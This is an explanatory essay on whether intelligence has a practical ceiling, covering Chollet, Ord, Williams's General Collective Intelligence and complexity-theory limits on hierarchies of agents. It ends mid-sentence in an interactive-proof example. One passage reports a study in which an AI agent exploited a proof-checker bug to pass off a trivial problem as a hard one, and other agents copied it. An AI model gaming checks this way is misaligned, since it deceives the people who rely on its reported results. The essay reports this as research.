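# Whether intelligence has a practical ceiling, and what that means for combining agents into hierarchies

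## What a ceiling on intelligence could mean

Intelligence, in this debate, is the general ability of a person or machine to solve problems, learn and reach goals. Researchers disagree about how far that ability can grow. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the question its modern form in 1965, when he imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an intelligence explosion. The argument assumes that intelligence can rise well above the human level with resources someone could obtain. If intelligence has an upper limit, or if each gain takes far more resources than the last, the explosion slows down or never starts.

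Companies and universities do things that none of their members could do alone, and AI developers now run many copies of a model as a team. Some proposals go further by joining several agents into a group that works as one agent, then joining such groups into a larger group, and so on. An agent here is a person or AI system that perceives, reasons and acts towards a goal. How intelligent such a hierarchy could become depends on what limits a single agent's intelligence, which could be any of several quite different things.

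### Two accounts of intelligence

Intelligence has no agreed definition. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter once collected about 70, as Brock (2026) recounts in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay against treating intelligence as something that comes in amounts. But much of the argument about ceilings depends on the difference between two accounts of intelligence.

On one account, intelligence is breadth of capability. Legg and Hutter measure it by averaging an agent's results over every task that a computer program can describe, giving a task exponentially less weight the longer the shortest program that describes it. A narrow system such as a Go program scores badly because it fails at nearly everything else. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, use this score as a loose guide and place human-level AI and superintelligence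 on a single continuum. To count as superintelligent, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The continuum has a top, because a theoretical agent called AIXI achieves the best possible score by definition. But no computer can run AIXI, so the existence of a top does not show where real machines will stop.

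François Chollet, an AI researcher, defends the other account. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. If two chess players reach the same strength, one after 500 games and the other after 50 million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs Chollet's benchmark, warns that developers can use unlimited training data to raise a system's skill, which hides how poorly the system generalises.

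An efficiency is a ratio, and ratios of this kind tend to have a maximum. Chollet called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" in March 2026 posts quoted by the economist Noah Smith on his blog, Noahpinion. On this view, raising intelligence is like making a ball rounder, because at some point the ball is almost a perfect sphere. Chollet places smart individuals near the bound but not at it. In the 2019 paper, he likewise gave no reason in principle why human efficiency should be the maximum.

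The two accounts disagree about whether speed and memory count as intelligence. Chollet grants that machines will think faster than people and recall everything, but he considers these advantages "besides intelligence", most of which people can also get from external tools. Under the breadth account, they count as intelligence whenever they let a system do more. Capability could therefore grow a great deal even if efficiency has a ceiling close to the human level. A country can generate more electricity by building more power stations, even though no station can turn more than 100% of its fuel's energy into electricity. Similarly, a thousand copies of an AI model may get through work that one copy could not, even though they learn no more from each example than one copy does.

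### Hard ceilings, practical ceilings and diminishing returns

A hard ceiling is a level of performance that no system can exceed on a given task. In noughts and crosses, for example, a child who has learned the game properly never loses, and no superintelligence could do better against an equally careful opponent.

A practical ceiling is a level beyond which further gains require more resources than are available, or are worth almost nothing. It can lie well below the hard ceiling. For example, perfect play exists in chess because the game is finite, but nobody has the computing power to work it out by checking every line.

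Diminishing returns are something else again: each further unit of input buys less than the one before. People often take this as a sign that a ceiling is near, and it is not one. Two sums show why. In the first, each term is half of the one before:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...

The total creeps towards 2 and never passes it. In the second, the terms shrink more slowly:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ...

This total eventually exceeds any number. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the four terms from 1/5 to 1/8 and the next eight. Each doubling of the number of terms adds at least another 1/2.

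The sums 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … both show diminishing returns at every step, but the first stays below 2 while the second grows without limit. After three terms they stand at 1.75 and 1.83, and after ten they stand at 1.998 and 2.93. Someone who had seen only the first few gains could not tell whether the total had a ceiling. Evidence about AI progress has the same problem, since measurements always cover a finite stretch.

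But "without bound" can also mislead, because a sum can grow without bound and still grow very slowly. The second sum needs 12,367 terms to pass 10, and more than 272 million to pass 20. If each term cost a dollar, someone with a fixed budget would soon reach a practical ceiling, although no hard one exists. Further progress would then depend largely on how fast the budget grew. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", the product of gains in hardware, spending and algorithmic efficiency, has been growing about tenfold a year. A process that followed the second sum, with ten times as many terms each year, would gain about 2.3 every year. Its progress would look steady for as long as the tenfold growth lasted, and would slow sharply afterwards.

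### Where progress might stop

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, studies the mathematics of AI systems building their own successors. He thinks the resulting growth in intelligence would level off somewhere, and lists six places where it might.

The highest ceiling is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game if its opponent started with too large an advantage, and it might be unable to predict chaotic systems or the behaviour of other agents. A lower ceiling is the limit on intelligence per unit of resource. Even with the best possible hardware and algorithms, a civilisation in this solar system could draw on only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding to the others would be slow.

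The next two limits come from how machines are built. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best algorithm that could run on the same chip. A new paradigm would lift either limit, but nobody knows when one will arrive. Training data may also run out or lack the relevant information. Ord mentions knowledge that people cannot put into words, and knowledge of context. Finally, the rise in intelligence may stall before it reaches any of these limits because of some weakness in the AI system that started it.

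Ord argues that growth in intelligence could level off well below the top of this list, so a superintelligent system need not be all-knowing or perfectly rational, as writers on the subject sometimes model it. Two intelligence explosions with different starting points could also end at different levels. Ord adds that a system's own size or complexity may halt its growth before it reaches any kind of optimum. That possibility matters a good deal for a hierarchy of agents, because its purpose is to combine many agents into a larger system.

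None of this establishes how far the ceilings are from human ability. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that intelligence is not one simple quantity and that capabilities can plateau, but they see no reason in this to expect a limit near the human range. They cite the gap between humans and chimpanzees as a precedent, since human intelligence has many limits and still put people on the Moon. Genewein and colleagues also think a plateau at or near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for collectives of AI systems. They concede that the known fundamental limits do not determine whether a superintelligence could do any particular thing, such as cure ageing. The chimpanzee comparison is similarly inconclusive, because it shows that one large step was possible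 from a lower starting point but not how many more are possible.

### Why the answer depends on the measure

Whether progress is slowing can depend on the scale someone chooses. Chess is the clearest case. Players' strength is usually given in Elo points, and Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity. In the underlying model each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. On the usual scale a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose that a chess program gains 100 points a year on an opponent who never improves, and leave draws aside:

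| Years | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Progress is linear in Elo and exponential in odds. It seems to have stopped by the measure in the last column, even though the program and its games are the same throughout.

Reliability behaves in the same way. A system that answers 99% of questions correctly makes one mistake in 100 on average, and at 99.9% it makes one in 1,000. Accuracy rises by less than a percentage point, but the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure, grows tenfold. As accuracy approaches 100%, the time between failures grows without bound. Ord argues that it can go to infinity without anything strange happening in the world, because the system has only stopped making mistakes at one kind of task.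 Ord extends the warning to a popular measure of AI progress, the time horizon used by the evaluation organisation METR, which rates AI systems by how long their tasks would take a human. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

Ord calls two measures "similar" if whenever one grows without bound, the other does too. Elo and odds are similar, so whether progress ever stops doesn't depend on which one is used, though whether it shows diminishing returns may. Accuracy and time between failures are not similar, but they have the same hard ceiling, since no system can do better than never failing. That ceiling is 100% when measured as accuracy and infinity when measured as time between failures.

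The useful measure depends on the job. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% matters very little for a single quiz question. In a task of 1,000 steps where any mistake means failure, the same improvement at each step raises the chance of success from about 1 in 23,000 to more than 1 in 3. Accuracy of 99% is therefore already at a practical ceiling for the quiz question but well below one for the long task.

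Intelligence may not have a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI systems are likely to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others, and to make surprising errors even where they excel. If so, a claim that intelligence has a ceiling needs to specify the task, because an AI system might already be at the ceiling in one field and far from it in another.

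### Limits of the task and limits of the agent

Some tasks limit how well anyone can do them, however intelligent they are. Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run, and a million forecasters working together would do no better than one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Noahpinion quotes, suspect that many real problems are partly like this. They describe an "irreducible error" in forecasting events such as elections, and think that trained people, particularly in teams, are already close to it.

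Other ceilings come from the limits of a single agent. One person can read only so many pages in a day, and an AI model can take in only so much text at once (its context window). Genewein and colleagues expect groups of AI agents to get around such limits by dividing the work. Chollet also notes in the 2019 paper that a limit on one human need not limit humanity's pooled abilities.

A limit set by the task applies to every group of agents, whatever its size or structure, but a group may be able to exceed the limits of a single agent. Ord's list of limits divides roughly this way. The limits of intelligence itself apply to groups as much as to individuals, and so does a shortage of energy, because the members of a group all draw on the same supply. Gaps in training data are a mixed case, because copies of one model share the same gaps, whereas agents with different experience could fill in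 for each other.

Adding agents does not remove every limit that a single agent has. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, argues from early experiments that parallel agents mostly increase speed, and that their gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. Smith argues that people in groups can share only the patterns they can individually notice and put into words. A pattern too diffuse for any one mind may therefore escape the whole group, however large it is, though a single machine with an enormous memory might find it.

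Recursive combination means joining agents into a group that acts as one agent, then joining such groups in the same way, level upon level. For example, nine agents have a day to answer a question from a 900-page archive, and each can read 100 pages a day. They form three groups of three. Each agent reads a different 100 pages, and each group pools its notes into a one-page answer, so the group behaves like a single agent that can read 300 pages a day. The three groups then pool their answers in the same way, and the whole behaves like one agent that can read 900. A third level would take 27 agents and cover 2,700 pages.

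The arrangement reduces communication. If all nine agents talked to one another, there would be 36 pairs. With three groups, there are three pairs inside each group and three between groups, or 12 in all. But the groups can miss connections between clues. Suppose one clue is on page 40 and another on page 700, and neither looks important without the other. Each group may leave its clue out of its one-page answer, and then nobody sees the two together, although a single reader with enough time would have. And if the archive does not contain the answer, adding more agents will not help them find it there.

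## Proposals to combine agents level upon level

Most writers on combining agents consider a single level, asking how capable one group of many agents could become. A few also consider groups of groups. Andy Williams makes the boldest claim of this kind in *Assessing the Potential Impact of General Collective Intelligence*, where he suggests that each added level could bring an exponential gain in problem-solving ability.

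### One large mind or many small ones

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the one-level version "collective superintelligence". His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains, according to the EA Forum entry *Collective superintelligence*. Today's companies and research fields do not qualify, because they are themselves current systems.

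Bostrom described two other forms. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster, and a quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, a collective is best at tasks that split into parts for many members to do at once. It improves when it gains members or organises them better. Any of the three forms might eventually build the other two, so in the long run they could all achieve the same things.

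The guide also explains why ten agents are usually worth less than one agent working ten times as fast. Someone who looks for a fact online at ten times the normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching at normal speed may finish only a little sooner than one, unless they find a clever way to divide the search, and they also have to spend time communicating. A group can try different approaches at once, but a fast agent could also try several in turn.

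In *AGIs as collectives*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) makes a similar comparison with size. Ngo considers a group of generally intelligent AI systems, which may be copies of one another. Developers would have good reason to build such a group, because copying a capable system gets more work out of it, and the copies could share what they learn. But Ngo thinks that one person with a brain twice the normal size would far outthink two ordinary people working together. The parts of one brain developed together and fit each other closely, whereas two people have to put everything into words. This is Ngo's judgement, and the paper offers no measurements to support it.

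In Ngo's account, groups have one clear advantage, which is that their members can change how they work together far more easily than anyone can rewire a brain. But training them as a group is harder. An agent that tries a new skill may get in the others' way at first, so the group's reward falls and the agent learns to stop trying.

### Williams's General Collective Intelligence

Williams, of the Nobeah Foundation in Nairobi, proposes a software platform called General Collective Intelligence, or GCI. It would join individuals into one collective cognition that could work on any problem, including choosing what to work on. A second-order GCI would combine GCIs, a third-order GCI would combine second-order GCIs, and so on to order N, where N might be "limited by the resources available". Williams argues that if the exponential gains are real, GCI would be the most important innovation in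 human history until it was surpassed by second-order GCI.

In *Defining and Quantifying an Exponential Increase in General Problem-Solving Ability Within Groups*, Williams sketches how the platform might work. When someone asks a question, software agents search a model of each member's knowledge for facts or methods that could help, including solutions from other fields restated in general terms. The platform then brings the useful members together, finds incentives for them to take part, compares their solutions and returns the best one. This requires a complete representation of meaning, so that people can exchange understanding as well as information. Williams assumes such a representation is possible.

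The same paper contains the derivation. Concepts are points in a three-dimensional "conceptual space", and a step of reasoning is a path from one to another. Intelligence is the volume of this space that a mind can navigate per unit time, and a person with an IQ of 100 can navigate 100 units. A group's space consists of its members' spaces put together, less the overlap. If there are N people, and each shares a proportion X of ideas with a proportion Y of the others, the volume is

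V = 100 × N × (1 − X) × (1 − Y)

Williams sets X and Y at 0.25 and N at 7.5 billion, roughly the world's population. That gives 421 billion units, so a GCI that could navigate the whole space would have an IQ of 421 billion.

IQ scores cannot be used this way, because they rank people against an average that test designers fix at 100. Someone who scores 140 does not have 40% more of anything than the average person. V also grows in proportion to population rather than exponentially, so doubling the population doubles V. The total is some four billion times the individual figure because it covers billions of people. Divided among them, it comes to about 56 units each, fewer than the 100 that each person started with.

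The formula has a more serious fault in how it treats overlap. For a single person, who has nobody to overlap with, it gives 56 units instead of 100, and for large populations it can be wrong by a factor of hundreds of millions. Suppose humanity is divided into four equal groups, each with its own field of 400 ideas, and each person knows a random 100 of the ideas in their group's field. Two people in the same group then share about a quarter of their ideas, and people in different groups share none, as Williams assumes. Yet all of humanity knows only 1,600 ideas, 16 times as many as one person, and adding another billion people would not raise the total.

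Suppose instead that each person has 75 private ideas and 25 that everyone in the same group knows. Two people in a group again share a quarter of their ideas, but the total is now about 560 billion. The size of the pool depends almost entirely on whether the shared ideas are the same throughout a group or differ from pair to pair, which X and Y do not measure.

### From holding ideas to finding them

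A large pool of ideas makes a group intelligent only if the group can find the right ones. Williams uses the example of a bird to argue that stability requires this ability. If the wind could carry a bird 100 miles off course at any time, but the bird could find its way around only one square mile, it could never reliably return to its food or its nest. To survive, it must be able to navigate anywhere the wind might carry it. Likewise, a stable mind must be able to navigate its whole conceptual space, and a stable GCI the whole collective space.

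The argument shows at most that a stable GCI would have this ability. It gives no reason to think that anyone can build one, which is the point in doubt. Stability also doesn't seem to require this ability, since a scientific field can last for generations although nobody in it can find every relevant result. Humanity's pooled ideas already exist without a GCI, but Williams says that human groups cannot yet reliably solve problems such as poverty and climate change. Similarly, the agents in the archive example held both clues between them but never put them together.

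Williams also assumes that the group gets through its enormous space in the same time as one person gets through a small one, and concedes that a different assumption about speed could change the group's IQ by orders of magnitude. Any time that members spend finding, explaining and checking one another's ideas would slow the group down. If the group needed a million times as long as the individual, its score would fall from 421 billion to 421,000, even with the volume unchanged.

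Williams acknowledges in *General Collective Intelligence and the Transition to Collective Super-Intelligence* that the case for GCI's problem-solving power rests on intuition, not rigorous proof, and that experiments have yet to confirm that conceptual space is a valid idea. Williams suggests that a proof might be too broad and complex for any individual mind, so people might need a GCI to understand why a GCI would work. Williams proposes building a small part of the platform, showing that it helps with one specific problem, and using that success to attract people who can build more. Others could at least test a small working part.

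### What a second level would add

Grouping people differently does not change what they know in total. Williams's formula even gives a lower total when people are joined in two stages than when they are joined all at once. Ten GCIs of 750 million people would have about 42 billion units each. Joining the ten by the same formula, with the same overlaps, gives 237 billion units, compared with 421 billion for joining all 7.5 billion people directly.

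Adding levels does bring growth if each level adds new members. In the archive example, each new level tripled the number of pages the hierarchy could read in a day, which is exponential growth. But it also tripled the number of agents, and each agent still read only its own share. A hierarchy that grows this way soon runs out of agents or the money to pay for them. A hierarchy of humans might not get past the first level, since a first-order GCI could already include everyone on Earth.

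Williams attributes the exponential gain to generalisation. A general concept covers a larger region of conceptual space than a specific one, as "vehicle" covers both cars and trucks. Once a group generalises well enough, one concept can contain both a problem and its solution, and the number of possible lines of reasoning then rises exponentially. Williams compares this to the step from animal to human intelligence and describes each further order as another possible "phase change".

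People make progress by carrying solutions from one field to another, so generalisation could well help a group. But Williams defines intelligence as the volume navigated, which is different from the number of possible paths. More paths can also make a search harder. In chess, for example, the number of possible continuations rises exponentially with the number of moves a player looks ahead.

A later version of the model has the same difficulty, because a higher order has vastly more possible combinations to search and no new way of searching them. Williams (2025), in *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution*, describes higher orders as hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join any number of points. A second-order link can join any set of concepts, and each further order links sets of links from the order below. Ten concepts form 1,024 possible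 sets, counting the empty one, and the number of possible collections of those sets has 309 digits. Williams also holds that every order uses the same four operations: storage, recall, intuitive reasoning and deliberate reasoning.

There appears to be no working GCI and no independent test of the model. Williams once looked through about half of the Google Scholar results for "general collective intelligence" and found that all the research on this model was Williams's own. The 2025 paper proposes testing the wider theory with simulations and historical case studies.

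### Groups of AI agents

Genewein and colleagues make a more modest case for groups, treating them as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside more computing power, new kinds of algorithm, and AI systems that improve AI. Even if individual systems stopped improving near the human level, cheaper computing could let developers run millions of them. The systems might trade in a market or form a fully automated company that pursues its own goals.

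In this account, human groups gain from working in parallel and from specialising. Today's AI groups gain mostly from working in parallel, because their members are often copies of one general model with different instructions. Whether near-copies can achieve more together than a single faster copy is an open question. If specialisation saved resources, a group could use them to add members, who could specialise further. Without such savings, a group that keeps growing on fixed resources eventually has to devote more of them to coordination.

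Genewein and colleagues also give a reason to expect few levels. Human organisations need deep hierarchies partly because people communicate slowly, whereas an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. If levels mainly compensate for slow communication, a well-designed group of AI agents may be broad and shallow, unlike Williams's tower of orders.

Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that might slow or stop progress: too little training data, rising demands for money and natural resources, the limits of neural networks, research that gets harder as a field matures, an "abstraction barrier", an "evaluation problem", and deliberate slowdown through regulation or public backlash. The abstraction barrier is the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts cannot form new ones from raw data. For example, a model trained only on science from before Newton would probably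 never reach general relativity. They think a large group of agents might still go far beyond human ability. They do not explain how a group could form a concept that none of its members can form, and they grant that removing the barrier may take a new kind of AI.

The evaluation problem is the difficulty of judging work quickly and accurately enough once it goes beyond what humans can do. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. The researchers who ran the study believe that the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in a human.

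Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), of Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. They say intelligence has always been social. Language let each generation build on the knowledge of the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy.

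They expect AI to continue this history through what they call "recursive descent", in which an agent with a hard problem starts copies of itself and gives each a part. A copy that gets stuck starts its own group, which dissolves once that part is solved. The new levels therefore form only when needed and are temporary, whereas Williams's orders are meant to last.

Their main evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In an earlier study, the team found that models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate between different points of view, and that this debate accounts for their higher accuracy on hard problems. Models rewarded only for accuracy also come to debate more. But one model produces every voice in such a debate and can see the whole exchange, whereas separate agents have to send each other messages and may leave out something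 important. The finding therefore supports argument as a way of reasoning, but is little evidence for or against dividing the work among separate agents. The historical examples also don't measure how much each new level of organisation added.

### What a hierarchy needs

Any proposal to combine agents in this way depends on four premises, and they have to hold between groups as well as within them.

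A hierarchy of agents helps only if the task can be split into parts that members can do separately and then combine easily. Reading an archive is easy to split this way, but a proof in which every step depends on the one before is hard to split, however many agents are available. Adding another level helps only if the parts can be split again, and at some point they become so small that explaining one to another agent takes longer than doing it.

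The members' errors must be at least partly independent so that members can catch each other's mistakes. Copies of one model are likely to share its misconceptions, so if every group consists of such copies, a second level will tend to repeat the mistakes of the first.

Somebody must be able to tell good results from bad ones. Checking the factors of a large number is easy, because anyone with a computer can multiply them together, but judging a 30-year economic plan is very hard. Hierarchies depend heavily on this judgement because when a group passes one answer up to the next level, the answers it rejected usually go no further, even if one of them was right.

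Finally, the effort spent on coordination must grow more slowly than the gains. Suppose that each agent has an eight-hour day and must spend six minutes of it with every other agent. Forty agents have 164 hours left for work between them. Eighty-one agents have none, because they all spend the whole day talking. If those 81 form nine groups of nine, and one member of each group talks to the other groups on its behalf, they have 576 hours left between them. The extra level saves this time only if six minutes is enough to pass on everything another group needs to know.

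## Arguments from computational complexity

Even if a thousand agents lost no effort to coordination and did a thousand times the work of one, they might not solve much harder problems. Whether they could depends on how fast the required work grows as a problem gets bigger. Computational complexity theory studies this growth mathematically, and several writers have used it to argue against a sudden leap beyond human intelligence.

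### Easy to check, hard to solve

Complexity theorists measure an algorithm by how its running time grows with n, the size of the input, such as the number of cities on a delivery route. They usually consider the worst case, which is the input of a given size that takes the most steps. A running time is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^3. Exponential running times such as 2^n eventually become far longer. For n = 10, n^3 and 2^n are almost equal, at 1,000 and 1,024. For n = 100, n^3 is a million and 2^n is a 31-digit number.

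The class P consists of the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time. The class NP consists of those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example on the blog Computational Complexity, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). An employee at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, since it has only 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a much faster way to find such a group than trying every set of 300 users.

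Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so a fast algorithm for any of them would give a fast algorithm for all. They include colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match, and a problem called 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether the n letters in a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" can each be set to true or false so that every condition is satisfied. Trying all the choices takes about 2^n steps.

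A problem is NP-hard if a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. Problems that are NP-hard and belong to NP are NP-complete. The P versus NP question is whether any NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm. Nearly all experts think none does, meaning that P ≠ NP.

### The argument for a ceiling

Ramez Naam, who also argues that parallel agents mostly add speed, made a complexity argument in an earlier essay, *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*. Chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard because even the crudest methods take time that grows with the square of the molecule's size. If designing a mind is similar, Naam reasoned, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new one only 70% as intelligent as itself. Naam also published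 growth curves in which almost any such difficulty prevents runaway growth.

The technologist Nathan Myhrvold wrote that some problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who work on them need never fear running out of work.

The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes both and fills in the missing steps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are in difficult classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
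2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than other agents can.
4. Solving a slightly larger task brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have small consequences in the long term.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore have small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has small consequences, all AIs together do too.
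8. So the arrival of intelligent machines will change little in the long term.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but considers each of the first five premises questionable or false. If any of them is false, the argument doesn't support its conclusion, though the conclusion might still be true for another reason.

Naam's 70% figure is also inconsistent with the example, in which a team designs a mind twice as intelligent as itself. The figure assumes that a team of intelligence 1 can only design a mind of intelligence 1. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, a mind of intelligence 2 could then design one of √2, or 1.41, which is about 70% of 2. But if the team can design a mind of intelligence 2, then by the same rule that mind could design one of 2 × 1.41 = 2.83, which is more intelligent than its designer. Gwern makes the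 simpler objection that an AI could always copy itself, and the copy would be 100% as intelligent as the original.

Myhrvold's own examples of machine success were chess and Go. Go, when played on boards of any size, is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, yet programs beat every human at it without playing perfectly. Machines can therefore far surpass people at a problem that remains unsolved in the theorist's sense. Gwern notes that by 2018 a human working with a Go program no longer improved on the program alone, which suggests that a combination of agents may be no better than its best member.

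### Hard in theory and solvable in practice

A problem can be NP-hard even if only some of its inputs are difficult. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, and no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Gwern reports that people have nevertheless solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, they found a route within 0.0474% of the best possible length. Programs that solve NP-hard problems like 3-SAT have handled planning tasks with more than a million variables and 108 million conditions. Programs can exploit regularities in city locations and airport schedules that the worst cases are not known to have.

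Agents can also take on a narrower problem than the theorem covers, and much of what people call intelligence is noticing that an easier problem is enough. A method that sorts any kind of item by comparing pairs needs about n × log n steps to sort n items, but one designed only for whole numbers of limited length needs about n. Some agents change the task itself. Warehouse owners can put barcodes on the floor to help robots find their way around, which is much easier than giving the robots human eyesight.

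Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, goes further and asks what a fast algorithm for NP problems would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they cannot already do by other means. Codes are an exception because their designers deliberately choose problems that are hard in the typical case, while practical problems such as planning delivery routes are not designed to be hard.

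Approximation also has limits. One example is the problem of placing cameras at as few road junctions as possible so that every road has a camera at one end. A simple method never uses more than twice the minimum. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed, implies that guaranteeing even slightly better than twice the minimum is NP-hard. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that an OpenAI model proved the conjecture, and that the conjecture makes it NP-hard, for a range of problems, to improve even slightly on the approximation a standard technique achieves. For these problems, approximating does not avoid worst-case difficulty, so an agent depends on getting easier inputs, which it usually does in practice.

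The claim that most important tasks are intractable is therefore weak. However, some tasks, including code-breaking and the worst cases of many planning problems, have no known efficient solution.

### What a thousand more agents can do

For tasks that really are hard, adding many agents only slightly increases the size of problem they can solve. If one agent can carry out 2^40 steps, about a trillion, it can solve 3-SAT problems with up to 40 variables by trying every combination. With 1,024 agents, each can take one of the 1,024 ways of setting the first ten variables and search the remaining 40, so together they can handle 50 variables, ten more than one agent alone.

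A hierarchy gains no more than a flat group of the same size. If three levels of ten make up the thousand agents, each level adds about 3.3 variables, because 2^3.3 is about 10. The next table compares this search with two other running times. It leaves out coordination overhead and assumes that the work divides perfectly. Few tasks divide this way, because steps that must be done in order limit the speed-up from working in parallel.

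| Running time | 1 agent | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 40 | 43 | 47 | 50 |
| 1.3^n | 106 | 114 | 123 | 132 |
| n^3 | 10,300 | 22,200 | 47,900 | 103,000 |

The entries are the largest n that each group can handle. When the work grows as n^3, each level of ten agents multiplies the solvable size by about 2.15, and three levels multiply it by 10. Adding levels therefore increases the solvable size much more for polynomial problems than for exponential ones.

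A better algorithm can help much more than additional agents. With a method that takes 1.3^n steps instead of 2^n, a single agent can solve problems with about 106 variables, while a thousand agents using exhaustive search can handle only 50. Exhaustive search would need some 59 billion billion agents to reach 106 variables, or nearly 20 levels of hierarchy if each level multiplies the number of agents by ten. But 1.3^n is still exponential, so once every agent has the better method, each additional level adds only about nine variables.

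One of Gwern's replies is that complexity classes ignore constant factors, such as hardware speed, and that good code and specialised chips can speed up a program by several orders of magnitude. An agent could then handle inputs several times larger than its rivals could. That is right for polynomial problems, but a thousandfold speed-up lets a 2^n search handle only about ten more variables, the same gain as from using a thousand agents. For exponential problems, Gwern has to rely on the replies about better methods and easier inputs.

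The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, argues that if P ≠ NP, the resulting limit plausibly applies to human brains as much as to computers. He says a machine could therefore outdo humanity just by having better rules of thumb than evolution gave us, without having to solve every NP problem quickly.

### Small advantages and large rewards

Even if the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, its rewards may be much greater, especially where agents compete. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen, whose chess rating peaked at about 2882, with Komodo, a program rated 3358 in 2016. Ignoring draws, the Elo formula predicts that Komodo would win about 94% of games and about 99.8% of five-game matches. Racehorses win by fractions of a second, and a shipping firm that cuts its costs by 1% or 2% may greatly increase a profit margin of only a few per cent.

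Advantages also accumulate. If one investor's wealth grows 1% a year faster than another's, the gap is about 64% after 50 years. Gwern's largest example is the human brain, which has 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's. Gwern assumes that each additional neuron added less benefit than the one before, yet humans still came to control the planet.

These replies undermine the inference that diminishing returns must have small consequences, but they do not show that the ceiling on what anyone can solve is any higher. Most of them also depend on competition, where a slight lead may be enough to win the whole prize. Without competition, as in forecasting next week's weather, a slightly better result may be worth only slightly more.

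Gwern adds that AI could transform society through the number of copies alone, without surpassing people at any single problem, because a program can be copied in moments while a champion Go player takes more than 15 years to train. Billions of human-level copies would solve an enormous number of problems, but judging by the table, the largest exponential problem they could solve would be only a little larger than before.

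### What a hierarchy can check

Arranging agents in levels does not avoid these limits. If the number of agents is polynomial in the input size n and each works for polynomial time, their total work is also polynomial, and a single computer could do it in polynomial time. So if P ≠ NP, no such hierarchy can solve every case of an NP-hard problem, however many levels it has.

Adding levels to a hierarchy can also let a checker verify answers it could never have worked out itself. The relevant class is PSPACE, the set of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much more. A typical question is whether White can force a win within n^2 moves in a chess-like game on an n × n board. A polynomial-time checker cannot explore all the possible games. A winning first move doesn't prove much either, because someone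 still has to show that it works against every reply.

In an interactive proof, the checker questions a far more powerful prover whom it has no reason to trust. Suppose a formula has 50 variables, and the prover asserts that exactly K of the 2^50 possible settings satisfy it. The checker turns the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 for each setting that satisfies it and 0 for each that does not. The assertion is now that a sum of 2^50 terms equals K. The conversation then goes as follows:

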